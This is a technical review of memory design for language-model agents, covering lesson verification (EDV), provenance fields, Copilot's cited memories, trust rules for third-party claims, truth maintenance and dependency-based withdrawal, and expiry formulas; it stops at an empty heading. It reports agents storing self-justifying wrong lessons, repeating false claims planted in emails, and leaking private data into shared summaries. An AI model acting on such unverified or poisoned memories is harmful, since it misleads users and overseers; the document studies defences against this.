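*Beyond Self-Reflection* presents the Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV) framework, which divides the work among different models. EDV targets the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent does something that the rules or feedback show to be wrong, and the stored lesson then recommends or justifies it. In the paper's example, a customer cannot pay for a reservation change with travel certificates. After the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try certificates again. An accurate record of the failure would not count as a trap.

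Two agents built on different models first attempt the task twice each, without seeing each other's work. A third model, the distiller, then compares the four logs with the task's rules and feedback, and proposes lessons with conditions for their use. Finally, the first two models review each lesson separately against the same evidence. A lesson enters the store only if both approve it.

The researchers tested EDV on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with rules that the agent must follow. Human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each lesson, found the trap in 22% of retail lessons from an agent that reflected on one run of its own, 11% of those from a version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs by one model, and 5% of those from EDV. On new tasks from the same three domains, agents solved 76.4% without memory, 81.1% with the four-run version of ReasoningBank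 and 85.1% with EDV.

The best evidence on correlated error comes from a fixed pool of candidate lessons, of which 20% are wrong. The writer in the opening example has the same error rate.

| Reviewer | Right lessons accepted | Wrong lessons accepted | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
| First model alone | 90% | 40% | 10.0% |
| Second model alone | 88% | 32% | 8.3% |
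| Both must approve | 82% | 12% | 3.5% |

If the reviewers' mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted about 12.8% of the wrong lessons (40% of 32%). If their mistakes had overlapped as much as possible, both would have accepted 32%, and the second reviewer would have added almost no protection. The observed 12% suggests that the two models failed on largely different lessons, unlike many of the models in the question-answering studies. One possible reason is that both reviewers could see four logs and the task's rules. The percentages also fit a sample as small as 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong, in which case only three wrong lessons passed both reviews.

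The comparison on retail tasks gives some idea of which parts of EDV matter. Here the agents repeated the tasks they had built their memories from, and the token counts are relative to reflection on a single run.

| How the memory was built | Tasks solved | Tokens used to build it |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with the agent reflecting on it | 82.9% | 1.00 |
| Four runs by one model (ReasoningBank version) | 86.0% | 1.63 |
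| The same, with two other models as reviewers | 86.4% | 1.86 |
| EDV without review | 87.1% | 1.75 |
| EDV with one model in every role | 86.6–87.1% | 1.85 |
| Full EDV | 88.6% | 1.85 |

Adding reviewers gained only 0.4 points when the lessons came from one model's runs, compared with 1.5 points within EDV. Using different models also gained at least 1.5 points over using one model. The paper gives no error ranges for these small differences, and changing the models also changes which one does each job. Still, the pattern suggests that varied evidence matters as well as varied reviewers. Runs by two different models may point to different causes where a single model would get the cause wrong every time.

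EDV used about 13% more tokens to build its memory than the four-run version of ReasoningBank, but 11% fewer when agents later used that memory. The larger practical obstacle is running each task four times. This is easy in a simulator that can restart from the same state, but an agent that has just refunded a real customer cannot repeat the task three more times to compare the logs.

Unanimous review also rejected 18% of the correct lessons, and it does not test a lesson by running it. The reviewers are the models that carried out the task, so they may approve a mistake they both made. While building the store, the agents could read lessons from earlier tasks, so a wrong lesson may have influenced later lessons. The researchers froze the store before testing it and did not study how well it would work over longer use. The experiment therefore does not show whether EDV would keep wrong lessons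 out of a store in the kind of loop Chen and colleagues studied.

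## Recording the source and evidence of each memory

A designer can store each memory entry with its provenance, a record of where it came from, what evidence supports it and how it has changed. A later check of the note about parallel test runs could then start from the two test logs instead of the agent's account of them.

### What to record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, recommends recording seven items for every memory: source type, time, author, supporting evidence, the transformation that produced it, confidence and update history. The table adds the claim itself and its scope, and gives an example record for the note about parallel tests.

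| Field | Entry for the note | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Parallel test runs break the database connection" | Gives a check one statement to accept or reject |
| Source type | Inference from tool output | Shows which kind of check the claim needs |
| Author | Coding agent, with its model version and session number | Helps a person find other entries from a faulty model or session |
| Time | Tests failed on 3 March at 14:02; agent wrote the note at 14:50 | Shows the age of the evidence as well as the age of the note |
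| Supporting evidence | Logs of both test runs and of the database, and the version of the code | Lets a later reader repeat the judgment |
| Transformation | A model compared two runs and proposed a cause | Shows where an error could have entered |
| Scope | This repository's test suite, on the agent's own machine | Limits where the agent applies the claim |
| Confidence | Low: one run of each kind, and no parallel run with the database already up | Helps decide whether the claim may guide action |
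| Update history | 10 March: agent wrote a second, similar note after reading this one | Stops a repetition from counting as new support |

The survey does not test whether these fields improve an agent's work. The best evidence is for the scope field. FGSE's probe tests let in a larger share of harmful lessons when lessons were not required to state where they applied.

The confidence field is more useful as a count of evidence than as a number from the model. An agent that rates its own note at 0.9 is only repeating its opinion, but an entry such as "one run of each kind" shows how few runs support the note. The evidence field should include the decisive lines of a log as well as a link to it, because the log may be gone when someone needs it. Copied lines can contain passwords or personal details, so the copying step needs a filter. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy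 of guidance from the security organization OWASP, recommends checking memories for sensitive data before storing them.

The update history needs the most care because it can make a repeated mistake look well supported. Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, links each fact to every episode that extracted, reaffirmed or invalidated it, and records the dates between which the fact held, so people can see when it changed. But if an agent writes the same mistake twice, the second note may count as a reaffirmation of the first. The record therefore has to include which memories the agent had in context when it wrote a new one.

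Records also need protection from later changes. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found none that reported protection against tampering. OWASP recommends keeping snapshots of the memory so that an operator can investigate an anomaly and roll back. The cheat sheet also recommends cryptographic integrity checks, which reveal whether an entry has changed since the agent stored it. An entry that was already wrong when stored, such as the note about parallel tests, would still pass these checks. OWASP separately advises validating AI-generated knowledge a second time before using it for a critical decision, and the source-type field shows which entries need this.

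### Observations, facts, inferences and revisions

The survey recommends distinguishing raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. In the coding agent's work, "Eleven tests failed with connection errors" is a raw observation. "The database accepted its first connection twenty seconds after it started" is a fact the agent could extract from the database log. "Parallel runs break the connection" is an inference, and "The tests fail if they start before the database is ready" would be a revision of it.

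Each kind of memory needs a different check. A program can confirm an observation by finding it in the log. An extracted fact needs to be compared with its source, as in ConsistencyGate. An inference needs a new test, because several explanations may fit the log. A revised memory should keep the old version and the reason for the change, or a later agent may read the same misleading log and restore the mistake.

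Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. The note influenced the second run, because the agent read it and then ran the tests one at a time. The run's success does not support the note's claim about parallel runs, because the agent never ran the tests in parallel. A store that records only the order of events cannot capture this distinction.

Some links in a record are more reliable than others. The software around the model can log which command ran and which memories the agent retrieved, and anyone can check those links against the log. A person or a model has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The agent's own reports are the least reliable, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. The software should therefore fill in the author, times, logs and retrieved memories, and the agent should supply the claim and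 its explanation.

Few memory systems record enough for these checks. The survey rated seven systems, including Reflexion, and found that all at least partly support tracing how entries are written and retrieved, but none fully supports handling conflicts or verifying entries against evidence. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater.

### Citations in GitHub Copilot's memory

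GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, gained a memory with citations in January 2026. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub says it first considered a background service to merge duplicates, settle conflicts, track abandoned branches and remove old entries. It expected this to be complex and expensive at its scale, and agents would still have to reconcile memories with the current code when they read them. GitHub chose instead to have the agent check each memory just before using it.

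GitHub's example begins with Copilot reviewing a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. An experienced developer has set the API version to v2.1.4 in three files, and Copilot infers that the three must stay the same. It stores a record with four parts:

- The subject is "API version synchronization".
- The fact is that the version must match in the client library, the server routes and the documentation.
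- The citations point to line 12 of the client file, line 8 of the server file and line 37 of the documentation.
- The reason is that a mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs.

When an agent later starts a session in that repository, the software puts the most recent memories into its prompt. Before applying this one, the agent has to open the three cited lines. If the code contradicts the memory, or a cited line does not exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent should store it again, which refreshes its timestamp. The check takes a few file reads and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. The check depends on the agent following instructions, because the published design describes no separate program that blocks an unchecked memory.

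Memories stay within their repository. Only people who can change the repository's code can create memories through their activity, and only people who can read the code can use them. This enforces part of the scope field, although a rule can still be too broad within one repository.

The citations show that three lines contain the same version number, but not that the numbers have to match. If a developer updates only the client file, Copilot should flag the two missing updates, which is the use GitHub describes. But an agent that compares the memory with the code could instead conclude that the rule no longer holds and "correct" the memory. The stated reason helps prevent this because it explains what a mismatch would break. A test that fails when the versions differ would be better evidence that they have to match.

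Line numbers are also unreliable, because an edit elsewhere in a file can shift them. Memcite is a Python package that checks the citations of memories. Its developers found that inserting one line into a file made all four memories that cited the file look outdated. They then made the package store a copy of the cited text and search for it when it moved. After that change, the package flagged only one of the four memories, and the text cited by that memory had changed.

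### Renewal and the 28-day limit

At launch, GitHub announced that Copilot's memories would expire automatically after 28 days. By June 2026, when the feature was still in public preview, GitHub's documentation described a limit based on use. Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry.

Deleting unused memories clears clutter easily, but how often a memory is used is a poor guide to whether it is true. A wrong memory with intact citations can last indefinitely if an agent uses it every three weeks. Under the design published in January, each renewal also made the memory more recent, and therefore more likely to appear in the next prompt. A correct rule for a quarterly release, however, would be deleted between releases.

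According to the documentation, Copilot may also keep a fact from a pull request that developers closed without merging, but should use it only if the current code supports it. A personal preference, such as short commit messages, cannot be checked against code. Copilot stores it with citations that may include the user's own words, and "uses its best judgment" to decide whether it still applies.

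GitHub has given people more control over Copilot's memory store as its use has widened. In March, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual paid plans (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In May, GitHub (2026) changed the permission prompt to state whether an entry will be a private preference or a fact visible to all contributors. GitHub also announced that administrators could export preferences for auditing and delete them in bulk (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026).

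### What GitHub's trials measured

GitHub tested the citation check by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in all the test cases. It did not publish the number of cases.

These errors were also the easiest kind for the check to catch, because each memory conflicted with the code and had a bad citation. The note about parallel tests could cite the line that sets the test runner to parallel mode, which exists and doesn't contradict the note. memcite's developers acknowledge that their tool has the same weakness. If a memory is wrong but its evidence file has not changed, memcite reports the memory as valid with full confidence. It can optionally check the content by keyword overlap or with a language model, but the model can make the same mistakes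 as any other model reviewer.

In a second test, agents worked through past tasks and filled the store as they went. GitHub added memories from abandoned branches to make the store unusually noisy. Using this store, Copilot's code review gained 3% in precision, the share of its comments that are right, and 4% in recall, the share of real problems it finds. GitHub gave no starting figures, so it is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

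The live trial measured how developers responded.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's pull requests that developers merged | 83% | 90% |
| Positive feedback on code review comments | 75% | 77% |

GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial compared memory with no memory, so it cannot show how much the citation check contributed. If few memories were wrong, unchecked memories might have produced most or all of the gain. A merge also shows only that a developer accepted the change, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the change was correct.

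A third group, with memory but no check, would isolate the check's effect. Detecting an increase in the merge rate from 88% to 90% by the usual statistical standards would take about 3,800 pull requests in each group. GitHub probably had enough traffic for that, since a two-point difference in feedback reaches the reported p-value only with roughly 18,000 rated comments per group.

### How summaries lose their source

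Copilot's citations point to code that the agent can open again, but much of what other agents remember comes from conversations, emails and tickets, which software often summarizes to save space. Suppose a contractor writes in a ticket, "I think staging moved to version 16 last week, but check with Ana." A first summary might read "A contractor reports that staging runs version 16 (unconfirmed)." A second summary that merges dozens of notes might read "Staging runs version 16."

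Both summaries keep the topic, so a search for the staging version will find either one. The second leaves out the author, the doubt, the date and the name of the person who could settle the question, so an agent cannot tell it from a version number that a tool read off the server. If the store then discards the ticket, nobody can recover those details. Each new summary should draw on the original text, or at least keep its source fields.

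Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested the effect of this loss with false claims in emails to invented users. When the memory store recorded each outside claim as a claim and linked it to the person who made it, the agent repeated none of the six false claims as fact. When the store held plain statements, the agent repeated three that resembled ordinary subscription, invoice and personal messages, but not the most absurd claim. Adding the word "unconfirmed" to a claim did not reliably help, because the agent could still assert it.

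On a further 14 questions, two stores that rewrote their material as plain text each failed two. The store with linked claims failed none, nor did an agent that read the full, unsummarized history. The agent's success suggests that the important thing is to preserve who said what, and that a special database is not essential. However, with only 14 questions, even zero failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, and Spencer does not treat the difference between the stores as statistically established.

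### Veracium's rule for mixed sources

Spencer built the results into Veracium, an open-source memory library described in the same July 2026 paper. It has two rules about trust. If the only support for a fact comes from a third party, the agent may never assert it as fact, though it may show it as a marked, unverified claim. And if a memory derives from several sources, it gets the trust level of the weakest:

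trust(derived memory) = min(trust(source 1), …, trust(source *n*)).

Suppose the user says that the refund tests run on staging, and the contractor wrote in a comment that staging is on version 16. An agent might combine these into "The refund tests run on version 16." This conclusion depends on both statements, so it can be no more reliable than the contractor's. Averaging the two trust levels would give the conclusion more trust than the comment deserves, and a doubtful claim could then gain trust just by being summarized with better ones.

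If the agent queries the staging server and gets version 16, the claim has independent support. It no longer rests only on the comment, so the ban on third-party facts would not apply. A store that gives the claim the lowest trust level of any source mentioning version 16 would not reflect this support. The store has to record which sources a conclusion needs together and which support it separately.

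If a summary takes the trust level of its least trusted source, large summaries also become nearly useless as evidence. One outside email among ten sources lowers the whole summary to the email's level, even if nine of the summary's sentences came from the user. Storing one claim per record avoids this.

Distrust of third parties can also make a model withhold useful information. When Spencer gave a model the complete history and asked 220 questions, five failed validation. Spencer attributes these failures to the model's refusal to assert facts known only from someone else's message, such as a relative's email. An agent can often avoid this problem by naming the source, as in "Your cousin wrote that dinner has moved to Friday." In another of Spencer's experiments, the system blocked payment demands regardless of the apparent sender but still recalled a relative's change of venue.

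Both rules depend on the author being recorded correctly. In the example code for Veracium, the application marks a billing email as third-party when it stores it, and the documentation calls the author field "the trust-critical input". If the application labels the email as the user's own statement, the rules give no protection. An accurate record of an event can also carry a false claim. In Spencer's tests, one claim returned through the log entry "received an auto-renewal notice at $890". The notice did arrive, but its arrival is not evidence that the user owed the money.

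The minimum rule would also miss the note about parallel tests. The note's sources are test logs from the agent's own tools, which deserve high trust, so the note would inherit high trust even though the model misinterpreted the logs. A designer can cover this case by treating the model's inference as another source, with low trust until a test supports it.

### Making the agent act on the record

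A label is useful only if it helps distinguish true memories from false ones, as the experiment with an invented company's figures showed, and if it changes what the agent does. A test result, such as "passed a parallel run with the database up", is better evidence of whether a memory is true than its author's name. But a model may read an accurate warning and still ignore it, as happened with the word "unconfirmed" in Spencer's tests.

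It is safer for ordinary code to act on the label. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, labels each stored passage as coming from its owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. It keeps the label outside the text, so a false statement in a passage that it came from the owner cannot raise the passage's trust level. When OpenClaw consolidates its memories, a program removes untrusted and system passages before they reach the model. However, the documentation acknowledges that a tool with the right access can still write to the memory files directly.

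The same approach works for the other fields. Retrieval code can skip an entry whose scope does not match the task, withhold one whose cited lines have disappeared, and label anything from a third party with the name of whoever claimed it. It can also treat every untested inference as provisional, keeping it in the store but not yet using it to guide action. This last rule would have kept the note about parallel tests out of the agent's instructions until someone tried a parallel run with the database up.

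## Withdrawing a memory and everything derived from it

A provenance record links a lesson back to its evidence. When some of that evidence proves false, the agent has to follow those links in reverse to find the lessons and skills that no longer have support.

Suppose the coding agent asks a company's customer server for 500 rows and receives 100. It stores the observation "The server returns at most 100 rows per request." From this it derives the lesson that it should request customers in pages of 100, and it writes an export script that does so. Later it finds a documentation page that gives the same limit, which supports the lesson independently. Then a colleague explains that the test account had only 100 customers, so the request never reached a limit. The lesson and the script can stay, because the page still supports the lesson. A month later, the company withdraws the page because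 it described an old version of the server. The agent should then stop using the lesson and the script.

The two obvious rules each fail at one step. If the agent removes only the false record each time, the lesson and the script remain in use after the second step. If it removes everything linked to the false record, it deletes them at the first step, when they still have support.

### Doyle: a reason for every belief

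Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) addresses this problem with a program that records why another program holds each of its beliefs. Each belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists the other beliefs it needs. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications lists only beliefs that are in, and "out" otherwise. An observation can be a premise, which has a justification that lists no other beliefs.

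"Out" means only that the program has no valid reason for the belief, so a claim and its opposite can both be out. A justification can also require another belief to be out, which allows defaults such as "use pages of 100 unless the server states another limit".

In the example, the lesson has two justifications, the observation and the page. When the observation is withdrawn, the program treats the lesson and the script as undecided if their current support depends on it. It then finds that the page still justifies the lesson, so it labels the lesson "in" again, and then the script. When the page is withdrawn too, no valid justification remains and both are labeled "out". They stay in memory with their justifications, so if the company restored the page, the program could label them "in" again without rederiving them.

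Circular support can make a simpler version of this procedure fail. Suppose the script contains the comment "the server allows at most 100 rows", copied from the lesson, and the agent later cites that comment as evidence for the lesson. Once both original sources are gone, the lesson and the script support only each other. A program that only checks whether each belief has a supporter would keep both. Doyle's system requires a chain of reasons that starts from premises and never loops back. Treating both beliefs as undecided breaks the loop, because an undecided belief cannot support another.

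### De Kleer: the assumptions behind each belief

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) replaces the single label with a list of the smallest sets of assumptions from which a belief follows. The lesson follows from either the observation (*o*) or the documentation page (*d*), so it carries two sets, {*o*} and {*d*}, and so does the script. If the lesson had needed both sources, it would carry the single set {*o*, *d*}. A belief holds when the program currently accepts every assumption in at least one of its sets.

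| Stage | Doyle's labels | De Kleer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources accepted | Lesson and script in | {*o*} and {*d*} both qualify, so both beliefs hold |
| Observation withdrawn | Lesson in through the page; script in through the lesson | {*d*} still qualifies, so both beliefs hold |
| Page withdrawn as well | Lesson and script out | Neither set qualifies, so neither belief holds |

The program doesn't have to relabel anything when an assumption is withdrawn. It can also compare hypothetical cases, for example to check whether it would keep the script if the page were wrong, which helps a designer decide what to verify first.

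However, the lists can grow exponentially. If a script depends on ten lessons and each has two independent sources, its list contains 2^10, or 1,024, sets. With twenty lessons, it contains over a million. Doyle's system uses only 21 justifications for the ten-lesson script, so it is the more practical starting point for a store used mainly to check what is currently valid.

### Belief revision: choosing what to give up

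Both systems work out what follows from dropping a premise, but neither gives a general principle for choosing which premise to drop when beliefs conflict. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson took up the logic of such changes in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Their theory, AGM, treats an agent's beliefs as a set *K* that includes all their logical consequences, and defines three operations:

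- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and whatever follows from it.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough beliefs that *p* no longer follows.
- Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* while keeping the set consistent.

Revision combines contraction and expansion: *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*. The agent first gives up whatever rules out the new belief *p*, then adds *p*.

AGM's guiding idea is minimal change, which means keeping as many of the old beliefs as possible. Suppose the agent believes that the server caps requests at 100 rows and that a capped server never exceeds its cap. If a request returns 500 rows, the agent has to give up one of these beliefs, but neither logic nor minimal change determines which. Gärdenfors and Makinson later added an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. The agent would probably rank the claim about this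 server lower and drop it.

Entrenchment in this sense can be useful, but a memory store needs to avoid entrenched errors. Ranking entries by how much other work relies on them would protect those errors. Ranking them by evidence from independent tests is safer.

The theory also fits agents poorly in two ways. It assumes that the agent always believes the new information after a revision, as Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. A tool's output can be wrong, so an agent has to check it first. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) also reviews the criticism that the original rules give little guidance on how one revision should affect the next, which is a problem for agents because they revise their stores constantly.

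### Whether to keep the reasons

Doyle's approach reflects what philosophers call a foundations theory, in which a belief is justified only while the reasons for it hold. AGM reflects a coherence theory, in which beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and don't need a record of where they came from.

Gilbert Harman defended coherence in *Change in View* (1986), arguing that people rarely remember why they first believed something, so a rule requiring reasons would make them abandon most of what they know. Keeping every reason would also clutter the mind. He discussed experiments in which people received false feedback about their ability at a task, and many kept the opinion it had given them even after learning that the feedback was false. On his account, people may keep a belief whose origin they have forgotten, but should drop it if they learn that the reasons for it were bad.

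Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that recording and updating justifications takes a lot of work, and that much of the same information can be recovered from an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how unwilling the agent is to give them up. If giving up one belief would make the agent more willing to give up another, the first is a reason for the second. Doyle replied in 1992 that the two approaches have more in common than Gärdenfors suggested.

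For a memory store, the foundations view favors keeping a source record with every entry, while the coherence view allows keeping only the entries and a ranking. The clutter argument is weaker for software, because disk space is cheap and a program can log sources without putting them in the model's context. A source record also lets an agent reopen the documentation page to see whether it has changed, which a ranking alone does not.

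Harman's argument does apply to older entries with no recorded source. Deleting them all would discard useful lessons, so a designer can keep them but mark them as provisional until a test supports them. Checking whether an entry agrees with the rest of the store is a poor substitute for that test, as the failure of the majority gate showed.

### Dependencies that nobody listed

Doyle's program received its justifications from the program that did the reasoning. A language model may write a lesson after reading thousands of words, with no reliable record of which ones influenced it. Software can log everything the model read, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that this log only approximates what the result depends on. The log includes irrelevant text and omits whatever the model learned in training. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar point about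 AGM, noting that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its memory, context, summaries and model weights.

The agent also has to notice when something it stored has become false. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model call to propose earlier statements that new evidence might invalidate, and another to check each statement and the new evidence against the original observations. For example, a new destination might invalidate an earlier recommendation, but a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel itinerary. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so the method may miss some cases.

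Even when a model has all the evidence, it may withdraw a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supports. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on choosing the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The statement that gave one candidate priority was then withdrawn. When another candidate had the highest score, the models chose correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, they kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time. A short written explanation before the answer raised this to 74.5%. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

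One alternative is to let a model extract the links and have ordinary code follow them. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the code on 64 scenarios with correct links. Code that followed every link found exactly the right set of affected conclusions in all 64, while code that looked only one step ahead did so in only 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given a 51,000-token record. Most of the difficulty is therefore in recording the links correctly.

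### Recording links with each conclusion

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built a memory called Tether for agents that publish software and other digital products. In one simulated history, the agent verifies a library that uses a model, which relies on a signing key, and the library passes. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the issuer has revoked the key, but doesn't name the library. When the user then asks to publish the library, a search returns the old passing result, which was true when the agent stored it.

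Tether adds a field to each result that lists the exact versions it depends on. Whenever the agent retrieves a passing result, code follows these links through the whole store. If any dependency has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and can run the check again. With the links, the agent published 0.3% of the items that had a failed dependency, compared with 62% without them. It also ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Distrusting all earlier results after any failure was as safe, but took 32% more checks than Tether.

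In the histories behind these results, the user stated the links in the same session that verified the item. When the links came in an earlier session, the model that writes the memory recorded only 84% of them, and the agent published 9.4% of the failing items. When they came in a later session, the model recorded only 66%, and the agent published 22.1%. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the recorded chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

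### Inferring links afterwards

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which tries to recover unstated links between memory entries. It looks for pairs of entries that might be connected, for instance because they concern the same task. It then uses a model to assess whether the second entry would still hold if the first became invalid and all other evidence stayed the same. This test separates pairs in which the second entry depends on the first from pairs that only share a topic. When an entry later becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws a dependent entry only if no independent, non-circular support for it remains.

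The researchers measured how accurately StateGraph identified the entries to withdraw, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed entries and needless withdrawals. It scored 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best existing memory system they tested and 46.7% for a model that read the full history without stored links. When StateGraph skipped the search for other support, its score fell to 68.2% and its rate of needless withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

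The benchmark has only 50 cases, all written by the researchers, and StateGraph's F1 score for the links themselves was 61.7%. The same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. A designer could at least have a different model test the links, or run the dependent skill without the doubtful entry.

### Withdrawing first and repairing later

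*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes everything derived from a bad entry out of use at once. The system then tries to rebuild each item from the remaining evidence and returns it to use only if the new version passes testing. The paper reports that six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected entries in use after a source changed or disappeared. MemoRepair left none when the links between sources and the entries derived from them were complete, a result its design guarantees.

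On a set of tasks that use software tools, MemoRepair rebuilt 45% of candidate entries after a correction and 22% after a deletion. It selects repairs by weighing their value against the resources they require. This achieved nearly the same results as attempting every repair, with about 60% of the resources. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends keeping a record of unresolved checks so that a later revision can return to them.

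Withdrawing a memory doesn't undo what the agent did with it. If the agent refunded a customer because of a false record, removing the record doesn't recover the money. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tool actions as derived from a memory. It records a corrective step for a reversible action and flags an irreversible one. Turning off this cascading withdrawal lowered task success by about 11 percentage points across 90 test cases.

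Withdrawal should also leave the old text available for questions about the past. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that keeps old entries and labels them. It answered all such questions correctly, while a method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% correctly. The benefit of following links was less clear in this test. Turning off link-following raised errors from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six older memories, so the model usually received the new evidence anyway.

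These systems differ in how they treat a derived memory that still has support from another source. The table shows what each system's rules would do with the page-size lesson if the observation proved false but the documentation page still supported it.

| System | Where the links come from | What happens to the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | A model records them with each result | Appears unsettled until the agent checks it |
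| StateGraph | A model infers and tests them | Stays in use if the model recognizes the page as independent support |
| MemoRepair | A record of what went into each entry | Leaves use until the system rebuilds and tests it |
| MemTX | The agent declares them | Becomes permanently inactive; the agent would have to store it again |
| PACMI | The researchers supplied them | Stays available, marked as needing verification |

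Only StateGraph follows Doyle's rule here. Tether's stricter rule suits its task, where an item passes only if every component does. For a lesson with alternative sources, Tether's rule causes an unnecessary check, but this is usually less harmful than using a false lesson.

### When a link is missing

All of these methods fail when the record of dependencies is incomplete. In MemTX's tests, agents sometimes copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. Every method failed every such case, with all five models, because the software had no record linking the summary to the source.

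One missing link can hide everything beyond it. If a share *p* of links is missing at random and a single chain of *n* links connects a false record to an entry, the chance of missing that entry is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Withdrawing a memory misses a derived entry if any link between the two is missing. With 1% of links missing, the chance of this is 1% for an entry one link away and about 17% for one 19 links away. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of MemoRepair's links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use. Removing 5% left 61.8% in use, close to the 62% expected for entries 19 links away.

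Short chains therefore make withdrawal more reliable. A lesson should link directly to the observation or page behind it, as well as to any summary in between. When a designer can't be sure that the links are complete, it is safer for the agent to ignore stored conclusions and check again before an irreversible action. The Tether paper gives the same advice for agents that must not publish even one failing item.

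## Lowering confidence in memories and letting them expire

An agent can withdraw a memory only after something shows that it is false. If nobody mentions that the staging server has moved from version 15 to version 16, the agent keeps using the old version number. A designer can limit the harm from such unannounced changes by making memories lose influence or expire unless new evidence supports them.

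### Four rules for ending a memory's use

The table applies four possible rules to the entry "staging runs version 15".

| Rule | What happens to the entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | It leaves use 28 days after the agent stored it | Treats facts that change weekly like facts that last for years |
| Gradual decay | Its weight in searches falls a little each day | Can bury an old fact that is still true, or leave a false one in the results |
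| Replacement | It leaves use when the agent reads "version 16" from the server | Needs a new observation, and a way to recognize that both facts concern the same thing |
| Named condition | It expires when the server's deployment file changes | Someone has to name the right condition in advance, and software has to detect it |

A named condition is the most precise rule when one exists, because it ties expiry to the change itself. Many lessons have no such condition. For example, no file in the repository changes when the database starts taking two seconds instead of twenty. A store can therefore combine rules, such as a named condition with a long fixed lifetime as a fallback.

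### What a 28-day lifetime removes

Suppose that facts of some type change at a constant rate, so that half of them are false after *h* days. The share that is false after *t* days is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If facts have a half-life of 60 days, 28% of them are already false when they reach a 28-day expiry limit. The limit doesn't remove facts that become false sooner, so in a store that gains such facts steadily, about 15% of those still in use are false at any time.

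Only 2.6% of facts with a two-year half-life are false after 28 days, so about 97 of every 100 deletions at that point remove a true fact. Deleting them makes sense only if acting on a false fact does more than 37 times as much harm as losing a true one. For facts with a 60-day half-life, the threshold is 2.6 times.

The lifetime should therefore depend on the type of fact. For only 5% of facts to be false at expiry, a designer would need a limit of about four days for the 60-day facts and 54 days for the two-year facts. Expiry can also trigger a check instead of a deletion. Reading the version number from the staging server takes one command, and a fact that passes can be kept for another term.

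### Decay formulas

Gradual decay replaces the cutoff with a weight that shrinks over time. In exponential decay, the weight after *t* days is

*w*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*),

where λ is the decay rate. The weight halves every ln 2/λ days, which is about every seven days when λ is 0.1. The Weibull formula adds a parameter for the shape of the curve:

*w*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/η)^κ).

Here η sets the time scale. After η days, the weight is about 37% of its starting value, whatever the value of κ. The shape parameter κ determines how the weight falls to that level, as in this example with η set to 30 days.

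| Shape | Weight after 7 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.5 | 62% | 37% | 24% |
| κ = 1 (exponential) | 79% | 37% | 14% |
| κ = 2 | 95% | 37% | 2% |

A value below 1 suits a mix of entries where many become outdated within days and the rest tend to last, while a value above 1 suits facts that hold for a fairly predictable period, such as the plan for a two-week sprint.

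*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for managing memory that includes the Weibull formula. The researchers did not test the framework experimentally. It removes or archives an entry when the entry's weight falls below a threshold. It measures *t* from the last successful retrieval, so each successful retrieval restores the entry's full weight.

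### Why retrieval should not reset the clock

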